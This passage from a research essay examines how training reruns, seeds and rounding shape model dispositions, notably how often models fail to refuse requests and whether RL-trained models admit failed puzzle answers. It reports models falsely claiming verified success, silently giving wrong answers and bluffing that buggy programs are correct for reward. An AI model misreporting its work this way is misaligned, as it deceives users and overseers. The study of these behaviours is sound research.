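If *h* is 0.90 for both models, each has a reliability of about 0.947, and the correction raises an observed correlation of 0.93 to 0.98. The table gives the corrected averages.

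| What the two models shared | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data and pretraining seed, in separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same data, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

The figure for reruns from the same seed comes from only one of the 25 collections. In that collection, models with different seeds correlated at 0.814, and models that shared a pretraining run correlated at 0.985, a difference of 0.171. Repeating the seed raised the correlation by 0.030, less than a fifth of that difference.

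Chang and colleagues also trained two models that each combined one earlier run's starting weights with another's data order. Pairs that shared only their starting weights and pairs that shared only their data order both correlated at 0.822, which was not detectably different from the 0.823 for pairs that shared neither.

On this evidence, which requests a model fails to refuse is largely contingent, and events as small as rounding errors can help determine it. The models learned to refuse during post-training, yet a new post-training seed hardly changed their profiles, whereas a new pretraining run changed them considerably. Itzhak and colleagues found a similar pattern in cognitive biases.

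The small benefit of repeating the seed is much less certain. It rests on three pairs of pretraining runs. The original correlated with its two reruns at 0.839 and 0.842, and the reruns correlated with each other at 0.851, while the three pairs of original runs with different seeds ranged from 0.793 to 0.833. The same-seed pairs were all higher, but each run appears in two of them, so they are not three independent tests. On harmless requests, the first rerun resembled the original less than models with different seeds resembled one another (0.793 compared with 0.851). More reruns could eliminate the benefit, but they would be less likely to eliminate the wide gap between repeating a seed and sharing a run.

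The models were also small, and all came from one family with one main recipe for post-training. The classifier that judged their answers missed many refusals. It counted 53 per cent of answers as failures to refuse, but the true figure was about 28 per cent, based on checks by hand. To see whether this had distorted the comparison, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models. With their labels, profiles still correlated more closely within a pretraining run (0.635) than between runs (0.479), before any correction for noise.

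Data mattered much more for how often a model failed to refuse. Differences between the collections of text accounted for 49 per cent of the variance in the models' overall failure rates, pretraining runs on the same text for 32 per cent, and post-training seeds for 19 per cent. These shares are imprecise (the 95 per cent interval for the data's share is 12 to 70 per cent) and are on a different scale from the correlations. Still, sharing the data raised the correlation between profiles only from 0.779 to 0.811, so the data had little to do with which requests a model refused. Whether refusal "returns" in a replay therefore depends on how finely a researcher describes it.

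### Making a run repeat on one system

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism from bitwise reproducibility. A deterministic program gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. A bitwise reproducible program, in their strong sense, also gives exactly the same bits on different kinds of hardware. Many machine-learning frameworks offer a deterministic mode, but it does not make a run reproducible on another company's chips.

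Determinism requires a fixed order for every sum that affects the result. DeepSeek rewrote the parts of its backward pass where threads had been adding to a shared total. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, each processing unit now adds into its own area of memory, and the program combines these partial totals in a fixed order. The company also made the result for each token independent of its position in the batch. It reports "minimal performance overhead" and says determinism helps its engineers trace sudden jumps in the loss. This shows that a leading developer considers deterministic training practical at large scale, but not that an outsider with different hardware would get the same bits.

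*Determinism and reproducibility*, the chipmaker AMD's guide to training on its own GPUs, recommends deterministic mode for debugging and validation but not for production runs, because it turns off several methods of speeding up the work. Even in that mode, runs generally repeat exactly only if the number of GPUs, the division of work between them and the software versions stay the same. In AMD's software for training models of the DeepSeek-V4 design, two parts of the backward pass still varied with the deterministic switches on. AMD found a configuration that repeated exactly, but it uses so much memory that it can handle only short texts. DeepSeek's success evidently does not carry over automatically to another implementation of the same design.

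Reported slowdowns vary with what researchers fix and how. Summers and Dinneen found that turning off nondeterminism in one software library reduced speed by about 15 per cent. Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that fixing the order of addition slows matrix multiplication by about 20 per cent. They also changed a compiler so that programs always add numbers in a balanced tree, merging totals in pairs. With that change, 19 of 27 test programs ran within 10 per cent of the speed they reached without a fixed order.

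Reinforcement learning is harder to fix because one program usually generates the model's attempts and another computes the gradient. The programs divide their sums differently, so they give slightly different probabilities to the same token even when they use the same weights. Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, report that forcing both programs to add in the same order can reduce training throughput by up to 91 per cent. They instead avoid sums whose order matters. In some places, each GPU computes complete outputs, which the program only has to collect. In others, the program converts partial results to integers, which add exactly in any order. With this method, training steps took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as with the unmodified software.

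Their experiment also suggests that rounding can make training collapse, as well as scatter its results. A 30-billion-weight Qwen model trained on the unmodified software performed best near step 220 and then collapsed. Its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 34.3 per cent to 2.2 per cent by step 300. With matching arithmetic, the model improved throughout. Each version was run only once, so chance may explain part of the difference. But Zhu and colleagues identify a plausible mechanism. The generating program more often picks tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the training program does, so the mismatch, unlike the effect of a new seed, tends to go in one direction and builds up over a long answer.

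Rounding errors also affect tests of finished models. Yuan and colleagues ran the same models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The models always chose the most probable next token, without random sampling. But when two tokens were almost equally probable, a rounding error could reverse their order and change the rest of the answer. One reasoning model's accuracy on a 30-question mathematics test had a standard deviation of about 9 points in bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. On a 500-question test, the standard deviation in bfloat16 was about 1 point. Researchers comparing replays should test all the models under the same execution settings, because different settings might otherwise cause differences in how often the models refuse or admit failure.

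### Replaying Open-1B

Open-1B extends deterministic training beyond one system. The model has 1.6 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens, using 48 Nvidia GPUs for about a month. Gensyn released the data, the code, a checkpoint from every 100 steps, and a program that can replay any single step on Nvidia GPUs, ordinary processors or Apple computers. The program does the cluster's work in sequence on one machine and checks whether the resulting bits match the published run.

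Replaying the whole run on one machine would take too long, so Gensyn plans to have many people check different steps. If every step matches, the published data and code did produce the model, which rules out undisclosed training data. Nobody could show this by retraining the model on ordinary hardware, because even an honest rerun would end with different weights.

The reproducible system was 5.2 times slower than optimized training on the full cluster and 6.8 times slower on a single eight-GPU machine. These figures leave out the fingerprint of the model's state that Gensyn recorded at every step of the real run, which reduced the speed on the cluster by about another fifth. To limit the slowdown, Gensyn used 8-bit arithmetic in much of the network, but this made the model worse. Its loss ended about 0.2 higher than in a comparison run with 16-bit arithmetic. The comparison run did not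 use Gensyn's reproducible operations, but it trained on the same batches in the same order.

One run like this takes about the same resources as five ordinary runs with different seeds. Exact replay may be worthwhile for verifying a particular model's history, but five different runs are far more useful for estimating how often a disposition returns.

### Finding the first difference

Exact comparison is useful to engineers even without full reproducibility. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the University of Michigan and ByteDance that compares a suspect run with a reference run bit for bit. The tool fixes the seeds, the data order and the choice of algorithms in both runs. It then records short fingerprints of the numbers entering and leaving each major operation, and finds the first place where the fingerprints differ. The runs are identical up to that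 place, and any later differences may simply be consequences of the first.

A ByteDance training run on about a thousand GPUs triggered an alert about the size of the gradient after more than 3,000 steps. Experienced engineers searched for the cause for five days without finding it. It was a race condition, an error in which the result depends on the timing of two operations, and it had corrupted a few rows of numbers on one GPU. The faulty run's loss matched a correct run's exactly at step 3,080 and differed by about 0.00001 at step 3,081, which is too little to notice in an ordinary comparison of loss curves.

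Zhou and colleagues report that OpGuard has helped diagnose about twenty production faults and has cut debugging from days to minutes. It does not suppress every kind of nondeterminism, and if custom code still gives varying results after the usual sources are controlled, OpGuard treats the variation as a sign of a fault. The method assumes that the two runs are meant to perform the same computation. If a researcher has deliberately changed the data, the first mismatch will be where the changed data enters.

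### What an exact replay can show

An exact replay always repeats the same outcome. Suppose that a disposition appears in one run out of twelve, and a researcher replays that run exactly a hundred times. The disposition will appear every time, but its probability in a new run is still 1/12. Exact replay alone therefore gives no evidence about whether an outcome is contingent or convergent. Gould's identical replay could be informative only if chance events could turn out differently after the restart.

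Researchers have to let something vary between runs to learn about contingency. Hardware nondeterminism provides variation without extra effort, but researchers cannot control it or reproduce a particular result. A deterministic system with a different seed for each run is better, because the runs vary and researchers can still reproduce any of them.

Replaying a training run exactly has some of the same uses as the LTEE's frozen samples, and in one way it is more useful. Suppose a behaviour is absent at step 10,000 and present at step 11,000, with no checkpoint in between. An exact replay can regenerate every intermediate model, so the researcher can find the step where the behaviour appeared. Thawing bacteria can't recover the generations between frozen samples in this way, because the bacteria would evolve differently the second time.

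Exact replay also lets researchers tell whether a change caused the first difference between two runs. If a researcher restarts from step 10,000 and replaces one document in the next batch, the new run matches the original until that batch, so the replacement must have caused the first difference in the gradient. On a nondeterministic system, the gradient might have differed slightly even without the replacement.

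The later effects are harder to interpret, because any change in the weights, however small, may grow the way the effects of a new seed would. Suppose a habit is missing at the end of the altered run. Replacing the document caused this in the sense that the habit would otherwise have appeared. But replacing an unrelated recipe or football report might have had the same result, so the missing habit is poor evidence that the original document taught it.

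A fair test needs a control for this. The researcher could replace the suspected document in twenty forks and an unrelated document of the same length in another twenty, using the same twenty seeds in both groups. If the habit disappears in four forks of each group, the content of the suspected document probably had no special effect. If it disappears in eighteen forks of one group and four of the other, the content probably mattered.

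Using the same seed for a changed and an unchanged run helps only as far as their outcomes stay related. If an outcome has variance σ² between runs, and paired runs correlate at *r*, then

variance of the difference = 2σ²(1 − *r*).

With *r* = 0.9, the variance is 0.2σ². With *r* = 0, it is 2σ², so sharing a seed does not reduce it. A change near the end of training may leave the runs closely related, so exact replay can make the comparison much more precise. The runs may soon be no more alike than runs with different seeds if the change comes near the beginning.

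Measuring a typical effect takes many runs, even when each run can be repeated exactly. Chang and colleagues compared pairs of text collections by the failure rates of models trained on them. In 23.4 per cent of comparisons, using one model per collection gave the opposite order from averaging over six models per collection. Repeating those single runs exactly would give the same wrong order every time.

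## A worked case: rerunning training to see whether a model still admits failure

Repeating only the reinforcement-learning stage of training takes far less compute than repeating pretraining, so researchers can do it often enough to see how widely a disposition varies. In September 2026, researchers at Stanford and Anthropic published results from a series of such reruns on failure disclosure, which is whether a model admits that its attempted solution has failed. They ran parallel replays, which differed only in rounding, and forked runs from saved states. They then changed the training to find out why the results varied.

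### A reward for success but not for admission

The main task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. Given 3, 5, 18 and 19 and a target of 10, one solution is 5 × (3 − (19 − 18)). A program can check any answer, so it is always clear whether the model has failed.

A failed attempt can end in three ways, only the first of which counts as disclosure. In one answer using these numbers, the model wrote that it had found no exact solution. In another, it gave 18 + 19 − 3 × 5, which is 22, without comment. In a third, it calculated that 18 − 5 − 3 = 10, presented this as a verified success, and then gave 18 − 5 − 3 + 5, which is 15 and uses the 5 twice.

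The researchers started with a Qwen model of 1.5 billion weights and fine-tuned it on 865 correct solutions and 135 truthful reports of failure. The resulting model admitted about 68 per cent of its failures on the test problems. They then trained it for 300 steps with a version of GRPO. At each step, the model made eight attempts at each of four problems, and the size and direction of the update depended on each attempt's

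advantage = its reward − the average reward of the eight attempts.

If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of the eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. A failed attempt gets −0.25 whether the model admits the failure, says nothing or claims success. The reward therefore favours solving the puzzle but doesn't favour any of these three endings over the others.

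To compare the finished models, the researchers collected 480 answers from each, 24 to each of 20 fixed problems. The solve rate is the share of these answers that were correct. The disclosure rate is

failed answers in which the model admits failure ÷ all failed answers that the model finished.

A program identified admissions by searching for phrases such as "unable to find" and "give up", which the researchers had chosen before the runs began. A human reader who checked its work found that it missed some admissions but never counted one that wasn't there.

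### Twenty runs with new seeds

The researchers repeated the reinforcement learning 20 times from the same fine-tuned model, with a different seed each time. The disclosure rate ranged from 0.257 to 0.903, while the solve rate ranged only from 0.340 to 0.490. The two rates were essentially uncorrelated, so the solve rate could not have been used to identify the models that disclosed failure most often.

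With roughly 280 failures per model, chance in sampling the answers would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.03 in the disclosure rate, but the actual figure was 0.185. The choice of test problems is a more serious concern, because the researchers had picked ones on which the starting model failed and admitted it. On 80 other problems, the disclosure rate still ranged from 0.12 to 0.88.

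They then tried other models and a second task, finding the shortest path through a small grid with blocked cells.

| Model and task | Solve rate (standard deviation) | Disclosure rate (standard deviation) | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 0.340–0.490 (0.047) | 0.257–0.903 (0.185) | 20 |
| OLMo 1B, Countdown | 0.375–0.492 (0.034) | 0.072–0.903 (0.255) | 20 |
| Qwen 1.5B, shortest path | 0.460–0.610 (0.044) | 0.000–0.986 (0.349) | 20 |
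| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 0.150–0.561 (0.122) | 0.000–0.770 (0.281) | 19 |
| Qwen 32B, Countdown | 0.302–0.619 (0.106) | 0.056–0.628 (0.238) | 8 |

The contrast is clearest in the first three rows. Solving also varied a good deal in the two larger models, so their results show that disclosure can vary widely at those sizes but are weaker evidence that it varies much more than ability. The 32B model had no fine-tuning on failure reports, only an instruction in the prompt to report failure, so the variation doesn't depend on recent training to make such reports. The phrase detector missed many of this model's admissions, and a correction based on reading its answers gave a range of 0.173 to 1.000.

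### The same seed with different rounding

A new seed changed both the order of the puzzles and the random choices in the model's attempts. The model might have become less candid in some runs because certain puzzles came early. To rule this out, the researchers kept the seed fixed and changed only how the computer divided its work.

Each update used 32 attempts. The computer can process all 32 together, or in smaller pieces and add up the gradients. The size of the pieces affects the total only through rounding. The researchers ran the training once with each of six piece sizes.

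| Attempts per piece | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rate | 0.186 | 0.519 | 0.836 | 0.787 | 0.848 | 0.644 |
| Solve rate | 0.463 | 0.354 | 0.435 | 0.412 | 0.365 | 0.327 |

The six disclosure rates have a standard deviation of about 0.25, at least as large as the spread between seeds, though six runs give only a rough estimate. The model's attempts in the first step were identical in all six runs. The runs diverged only after the first update, when slightly different weights produced different attempts, which then led to different updates.

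The researchers also repeated one setting five times on two machines with the same type of GPU. All five repeats matched bit for bit, so uncontrolled hardware variation can't explain the differences between settings. But each setting was run with only one seed, so the results don't show that smaller pieces make a model less candid. With another seed, the order of the settings might be entirely different.

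### Ten futures from one saved state

The 20 original runs suggested that the rounding differences did not settle disclosure at the start of training, although they were present from the first update. The standard deviation of disclosure across runs was 0.061 at step 15, 0.139 at step 150 and 0.185 at step 300, and a run's rank at step 150 only weakly predicted its rank at the end. Kwok and colleagues, by contrast, had found that image networks were most sensitive to tiny disturbances early in training.

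The researchers tested this more directly by forking runs. They restored a run's complete state at step 150, including the optimizer and the order of the remaining puzzles, and started ten continuations from it. The continuations differed only in the random choices in the model's later attempts. For one run, they ended with disclosure rates from 0.112 to 0.880, so halfway through training it could still become either a model that usually admitted failure or one that rarely did.

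That was the widest spread among eight such tests, which started from two saved points, steps 150 and 240, in each of four runs. Four tests measured admissions, and four measured a neutral sentence the model had learned to write after failing. The standard deviation within a test ranged from 0.07 to 0.27, with a median of 0.10. Complete reruns had standard deviations of about 0.14 to 0.23, depending on the wording of the admission, so the first half of training usually mattered too.

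The same two runs, forked later, show how their prospects changed:

- In the run with the widest spread, forks from step 240 ended between 0.177 and 0.530. None came near the 0.880 that a fork from step 150 had reached, so the run had probably lost much of its chance of ending with a high rate.
- In the other run, forks ended between 0.556 and 0.911 from step 150 and between 0.605 and 0.871 from step 240. This run was already likely to stay fairly candid at step 150.

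### What training had left open

The forks showed that later chance events could change the outcome, but not why admissions were so sensitive to them. One possible cause was the negative advantage of failed attempts, which leads the update to make every word of a failed attempt less probable, including the admission at the end. In all 517 groups of attempts where this effect could arise, it worked against reporting failure.

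The researchers tried shielding the admission from the update. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, this raised disclosure by an average of 0.19. But in three larger experiments, with 15 to 20 pairs each, there was no clear change in the average or the spread. Removing the negative advantage from failures altogether did not detectably reduce the spread either, and it lowered the solve rate by about 6 points. The penalty may discourage admissions in some runs, but it doesn't account for the differences between them.

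Another possible explanation for the spread was that any behaviour would vary if training neither rewarded nor penalised it, whether or not it involved failure. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned models to use neutral sentences, which did not affect the reward, and then ran the same reinforcement learning 20 times for each row of the table.

| What fine-tuning taught the model to write | Range after reinforcement learning |
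|---|---|
| "Thanks for the question", in a random half of answers | 0.00–0.90 |
| The same phrase, only when the prompt contained "Marker: A" | 0.993–1.000 |
| A polite closing remark after solving a puzzle | 0.796–1.000 |
| "Roses are red, violets are blue", after failing | 0.10–0.91 |
| "A copper kettle rests on the kitchen shelf", after failing | 0.59–0.94 |

The second row shows how often models followed the rule, which was to use the phrase with marker A and omit it with marker B. In 19 of the 20 runs, they followed it every time. The comparison between the first two rows is the most informative because the phrase and the task were the same. Reinforcement learning barely changed how models used the phrase when a visible cue determined its use, but when nothing in the prompt did, some runs lost the phrase completely and others used it in most answers.

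Behaviours that training constrains only weakly are therefore the most likely to vary between runs, and admitting failure is one of them. Fine-tuning alone had established the marker rule, so the constraint doesn't have to come from the reward. The sentence's meaning doesn't explain the variation either, because the line about roses varied at least as much as some wordings of the admission.

A likely mechanism resembles how the colour mutation spread in the LTEE, where a beneficial mutation in the same cell carried it along. If the attempts that happen to succeed in one training step also contain a thank-you, the update makes thanking more likely, and more of the next batch contains it. Thanking would become less likely if the successful attempts happened to lack it. When the cue is clear, nearly all of the model's attempts at a puzzle include the phrase or nearly all omit it, so chance differences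 in which attempts succeed have little effect.

Researchers knew of the general problem before language models became assistants. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on ordinary test questions ranged only from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent. But accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent on pairs that swapped the subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They found that such models could behave very differently elsewhere, and gave examples from medical imaging to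 language.

Behaviour that the reward does act on can repeat in considerable detail. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) compared reinforcement-learning runs by different groups on the same two base models. Runs from the same base model tended to improve on the same hard mathematics problems, but this agreement explained only 28 to 36 per cent of the variation in a single run's gains. The pattern of gains also depended on the base model, with a correlation of only 0.25 between the two.

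### Rewarding admissions, or penalising drift

The most direct remedy would be to reward admissions, and the Stanford and Anthropic researchers found that this can raise or restore them. It works only while some of the model's attempts still end in an admission. The size of the reward matters as well. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied models that judge whether a program is correct. Calling it correct earned a payment *b* without any check, while calling it buggy earned *r* if the model supplied an input on which the program failed. If the model finds a valid input with probability *p*, honesty pays better on buggy programs when

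*p* × *r* ÷ *b* > 1.

For a model with *p* = 0.735, *r* must be more than about 1.36 times *b*. In these experiments and similar ones on logic and arithmetic, no run above the threshold ended with the model nearly always bluffing. Runs close to the threshold could end differently even when they differed only in their seed. When *r* reached 3 times *b*, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

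The Stanford and Anthropic researchers wanted a method that would not need a separate reward for every behaviour worth keeping. They added a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, applied to every token of failed answers in the correct format. For each token, the penalty is proportional to

*e*^*d* − *d* − 1, where *d* = ln(starting model's probability ÷ current model's probability).

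This is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If the starting model gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the current model gives it 0.3, then *d* is 0.69 and the result is 0.31. The researchers multiplied this quantity by a fixed coefficient of 0.04.

Over 20 runs of the 1.5B model on Countdown, the penalty cut the standard deviation of disclosure from 0.189 to 0.089. (The first figure differs from the earlier 0.185 because the researchers sampled new answers from the same models.) The average disclosure rate hardly changed, but the solve rate fell by about 6 points. On the shortest-path task, the standard deviation fell to 30 per cent of its earlier value, and the solve rate fell by about 8 points.

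Slower learning explains part of the improvement. Without the penalty, the models had reached about the same solve rate by step 150, when the standard deviation of disclosure was 0.139. The penalised runs' standard deviation was still 36 per cent lower.

The results were better at 7B. The researchers began with 11 pairs of runs, then fixed a plan for eight more, and the spread narrowed in both sets. Over all 19 pairs, the standard deviation fell from 0.281 to 0.090 and the solve rate rose by 7 points. With a broader measure of admission, the average disclosure rate rose from 0.52 to 0.84. False claims of success fell from 27 to 14 per cent of failures. This was one model on one task, so it doesn't show that the penalty has no downside in larger models.

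The researchers ran further forks to test whether the penalty made training less sensitive to later chance. They took ten states at step 150 from runs that had used the penalty, and continued each with the penalty on and with it off. The standard deviation among forks from the same state was 0.138 with the penalty off and 0.065 with it on. Switching the penalty on partway through runs that had trained without it gave a smaller reduction, which could have been due to chance.

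Applying the penalty only around the point where an admission would begin had no detectable effect, though this covered less than 2 per cent of the tokens. Applying it only to the failed reasoning before that point worked about as well as the full penalty and hurt solving about as much. The same words probably matter for both solving the puzzle and reporting failure, which would explain why the researchers could not easily stabilise reporting without slowing solving.

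In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) used a related method for control problems, drawing independent runs toward a common starting preference over actions. This reduced the differences between the runs' behaviour by up to a factor of 100 while keeping performance competitive. But a penalty of this kind preserves the starting model's existing behaviour, so if that model seldom admits failure, the penalty could make it stay silent more consistently across runs.

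### Other models and longer training

The puzzles made failure easy to identify, but results on them don't establish how often disclosure varies in deployed assistants. Even on Countdown, disclosure did not vary widely across three runs each of a Gemma model and a distilled Qwen model, and a Phi model kept admitting failure at a high rate while its solve rate varied. Three runs are too few to establish that any of these models is stable. Eight runs with PPO, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, gave disclosure rates between 0.673 and 0.814. Their solve rates were also lower and closer together, so the algorithm may not be the reason for the narrower range.

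The results also depend on stopping at step 300. The researchers continued three of the 1.5B runs to step 600, and by then the measured disclosure rate was 0.039 in one and zero in the other two. Perhaps admissions were disappearing in every run, and the runs differed at step 300 because some were declining faster than others. But the rates in five 7B runs still ranged from 0 to 0.918 at step 600, which suggests that longer training doesn't always remove the differences.

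Some of the apparent decline was a change in wording. In a distilled 1.5B model trained to step 1,200, the phrase detector's rate fell to 0.067, but broader measures that counted other ways of admitting failure still gave about 0.9.

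## How many reruns are needed and how to read their spread

The 20 retrainings in the failure-disclosure study produced 9,600 answers, but these provide only 20 observations of how candid a model becomes through training. The unit of analysis, or what counts as one observation, must be something that could have turned out differently on its own. In a replay, this is the training run or the population, not the prompt, the answer or the cell. Blount, Borland and Lenski counted one success when a plate in the citrate replays grew 137 citrate-using colonies, because the colonies probably descended from a single mutation. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) applies the same rule to agents that learn to find a ball in small grid worlds. It treats each training seed as one observation and does not count the 64 maps used to test each agent as replicates.

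### A thousand answers from one model

Suppose that a model admits failure in 500 of 1,000 failed attempts. The usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or about 3 percentage points. That margin applies only to this model. To estimate the average over all the models that the same training could produce, a researcher needs

variance of the estimate = V_run ÷ R + V_answer ÷ (R × A),

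where R is the number of runs, A is the number of answers from each, V_run is the variance between runs and V_answer is the variance between answers from one model. In the failure-disclosure study the standard deviation between runs was 0.185. With that spread, 1,000 answers from one run give a standard error of about 0.19, and a million answers would hardly improve it. Ten runs with 100 answers each give about 0.06.

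A margin of error based on the number of test questions can be too narrow or too wide for comparing runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a 1,000-question test with a margin of 3.4 points, but changing the seed moved the score by 7.7. On the 100-question COPA test, Madaan and colleagues report a margin of 8.3 points for a single model, while the standard deviation between seeds was only about 2. All their models answered the same questions, so an unusually easy set would have raised every score.

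Repeated measurements during training can also look like extra evidence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports an experiment that split ten runs, identical except for their seeds, into two groups of five and compared the groups across the whole of training. The difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.0016, even though it was due only to chance. Successive points on one training curve depend on the same seed, so a test that treats them as independent will exaggerate the evidence.

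What counts as a run depends on the question. Ten forks from one checkpoint are ten observations of what can happen after that checkpoint, but only one observation of the training before it.

### Outcomes that happen or don't

If a disposition appears in all of *n* runs, the lower 95 per cent limit on its probability *p* is found by solving *p*ⁿ = 0.05. For 20 runs this is 0.05^(1/20), or 0.86, so a disposition that fails to appear one time in eight could still appear in all 20. If none of the 20 runs shows the disposition, the upper limit is 0.14.

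For an outcome that never appears, 3 ÷ *n* approximates the upper limit on its probability well. The original Qwen model did not reasoned in Greek on any of 1,000 questions, so Kirouane and Petrocheilos used this shortcut to get a limit of 0.3 per cent. That limit describes one model's answers. Their three retrained models all reasoned in Greek, but three successes in three runs give a lower limit of only 0.37 on the probability that another run would do the same. Any greater confidence must come from other evidence, such as the similar results with other companies' models.

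Citrate use evolved in one of twelve populations, so the exact two-sided 95 per cent interval for the probability of it evolving in a given population runs from about 0.2 to 38 per cent. If the true probability were at the lower end, there would be a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing one or more successes in twelve. At the upper end, there would be the same chance of seeing one or none. The interval assumes that the researchers had chosen the outcome in advance, but they noticed citrate use because it had happened, so the true probability may well be lower than one in twelve.

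Rare outcomes are easy to miss. The probability of seeing a one-in-ten outcome at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 72 per cent for 12 runs and first reaches 95 per cent at 29 runs.

Very small experiments can't give a low p-value, even when every run in one group outscores every run in the other. With three runs per group, there are 20 ways to divide the six scores, and in two of them one group has the three highest scores. An exact two-sided rank test therefore can't give a p-value below 2 ÷ 20, or 0.10. With four runs per group, the minimum is 2 ÷ 70, or about 0.03. If the runs come in pairs that share a seed, a two-sided test that reverses the signs of the differences has a minimum of 2 ÷ 2ⁿ for n pairs, so it needs at least six pairs to get below 0.05.

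### Adaptation, chance and history

Many dispositions vary by degree, and a yes-or-no count discards that information. In the maltose experiment, Travisano and colleagues divided a graded outcome into contributions from adaptation, chance and history. Their design fits a nested model, so called because each replicate belongs to only one founder:

y_ijk = μ + H_i + C_ij + e_ijk.

Here y is a measured score, μ is the overall mean, H_i is the effect of founder *i*, C_ij is the effect of chance on copy *j* of that founder, and e_ijk is the error in measurement *k*. The three contributions are

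- adaptation = average final score − average score of the founders;
- chance = variance among copies of one founder − variance due to measurement error;
- history = variance of the founders' final averages − (observed variance among copies ÷ number of copies).

The last subtraction is needed because each founder's average comes from only a few copies, so the averages would differ somewhat even if history had no effect.

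The following figures are invented. A researcher takes one checkpoint from each of four pretraining runs, makes five forks of each, and trains all 20 forks with the same reinforcement learning. Each fork's score is the rate at which it admits failure.

| Checkpoint (invented) | Rate before | Rates in the five forks | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.00625 |
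| B | 0.72 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.00625 |
| C | 0.76 | 0.55, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.01250 |
| D | 0.64 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.00625 |

The average rate falls from 0.68 to 0.55, so adaptation is −0.13. In training, "adaptation" means the average change, whether or not it is an improvement.

The average variance among forks of one checkpoint is 0.0078. A rate *p* measured from *m* independent answers has an error variance of about *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*. If each rate comes from 100 failed answers, this error variance averages 0.0023. Subtracting it leaves a variance due to chance of 0.0078 − 0.0023 = 0.0055, which is a standard deviation of 0.074.

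The four averages have a variance of 0.0167. Subtracting 0.0078 ÷ 5 leaves a variance of 0.0151 due to history, or a standard deviation of 0.123. History accounts for about 73 per cent of the real variance between forks. The checkpoints' rates had a standard deviation of 0.073 before reinforcement learning, so the training seems to have widened the differences between them.

However, four founders give only a rough estimate. If founder averages are normally distributed, the 95 per cent interval for their standard deviation runs from about 0.07 to 0.48. Adding more founder checkpoints would narrow this interval much more than adding forks of the same four.

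Biologists still use this division. *The roles of history, chance, and natural selection* (Santos-Lopez, Marshall and colleagues, 2021) applied it to *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a bacterium that causes hospital infections. Six clones had already evolved resistance to one antibiotic, three in biofilms and three in free-floating cultures. Each clone founded three populations that then faced a second antibiotic, ceftazidime. After three days at a low dose, history accounted for 61.7 per cent of the effect on resistance, selection for 30.7 per cent and chance for 7.6 per cent. After twelve days of rising doses, selection accounted for 47.8 per cent and history for 31.4 per cent.

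The researchers measured selection as a change in the average, and history and chance as standard deviations, then scaled the three to add up to 100 per cent, so these percentages are not shares of variance. History's share can therefore fall when the average moves further, even if the differences between founders stay the same. *The Repeatability of Adaptive Radiation During Long-Term Experimental Evolution of Escherichia coli* explains that taking the square root of the variance puts chance in the same units as adaptation. It also divides chance by adaptation to get an index of parallelism, which is low when populations have changed a lot but remain similar to one another.

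Santos-Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that the moment of measurement is arbitrary. *Laboratory Selection Quickly Erases Historical Differentiation* addresses this by estimating history and chance in each generation studied, and researchers could do the same for models using saved checkpoints. Researchers can also divide history into layers. Smith and colleagues took four natural strains of *E. coli* and made versions of each with either no added mutation or one of three, to separate deep history (the strain) from shallow history (the mutation). A similar experiment with models could cross several pretraining runs with several kinds of earlier fine-tuning.

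### Differences that disappear on a second test

The formula for error variance assumes independent answers, but answers to the same prompt often resemble each other. A more general method is to test each finished model again with fresh randomness. Any difference between two tests of the same weights must be measurement noise, so researchers can use these differences to estimate the noise variance and subtract it from the variance between runs.

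Reveron-Fonseca re-evaluated each of 60 runs three times. The agents' final success rates were fairly reliable. A yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had "acquired" the task was much less reliable, since 76 per cent of its variation between seeds was evaluation noise. To pass, an agent had to score at least 75 per cent in two consecutive checks, so a little luck could reverse the verdict for an agent near that threshold. Detecting a 10-point difference between two kinds of agent would take about ten pairs of runs using the success rate, but about a hundred using the verdict.

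Noise can account for nearly all the apparent differences between seeds. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes networks that averaged 94.42 per cent accuracy, with some scoring above 95. To find out whether those seeds were really better, the researchers split the test questions into two halves and trained 60,000 networks for each of several training lengths. After long training, a high score on one half hardly predicted a high score on the other, which suggests that the high scores were mostly due to chance on those particular questions.

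In the failure-disclosure study, by contrast, sampling error accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variance between the 20 retrained models.

### One broad spread or two clusters

Suppose half the runs in a set end with a disclosure rate near 0.1 and the other half near 0.9. The average is 0.5, but no run produced a model with a rate near 0.5. The average could rise to 0.6 because every model became slightly more candid, or because one run in eight moved from the low group to the high one. The standard deviation would be nearly the same in both cases, so researchers should plot every run as a separate point.

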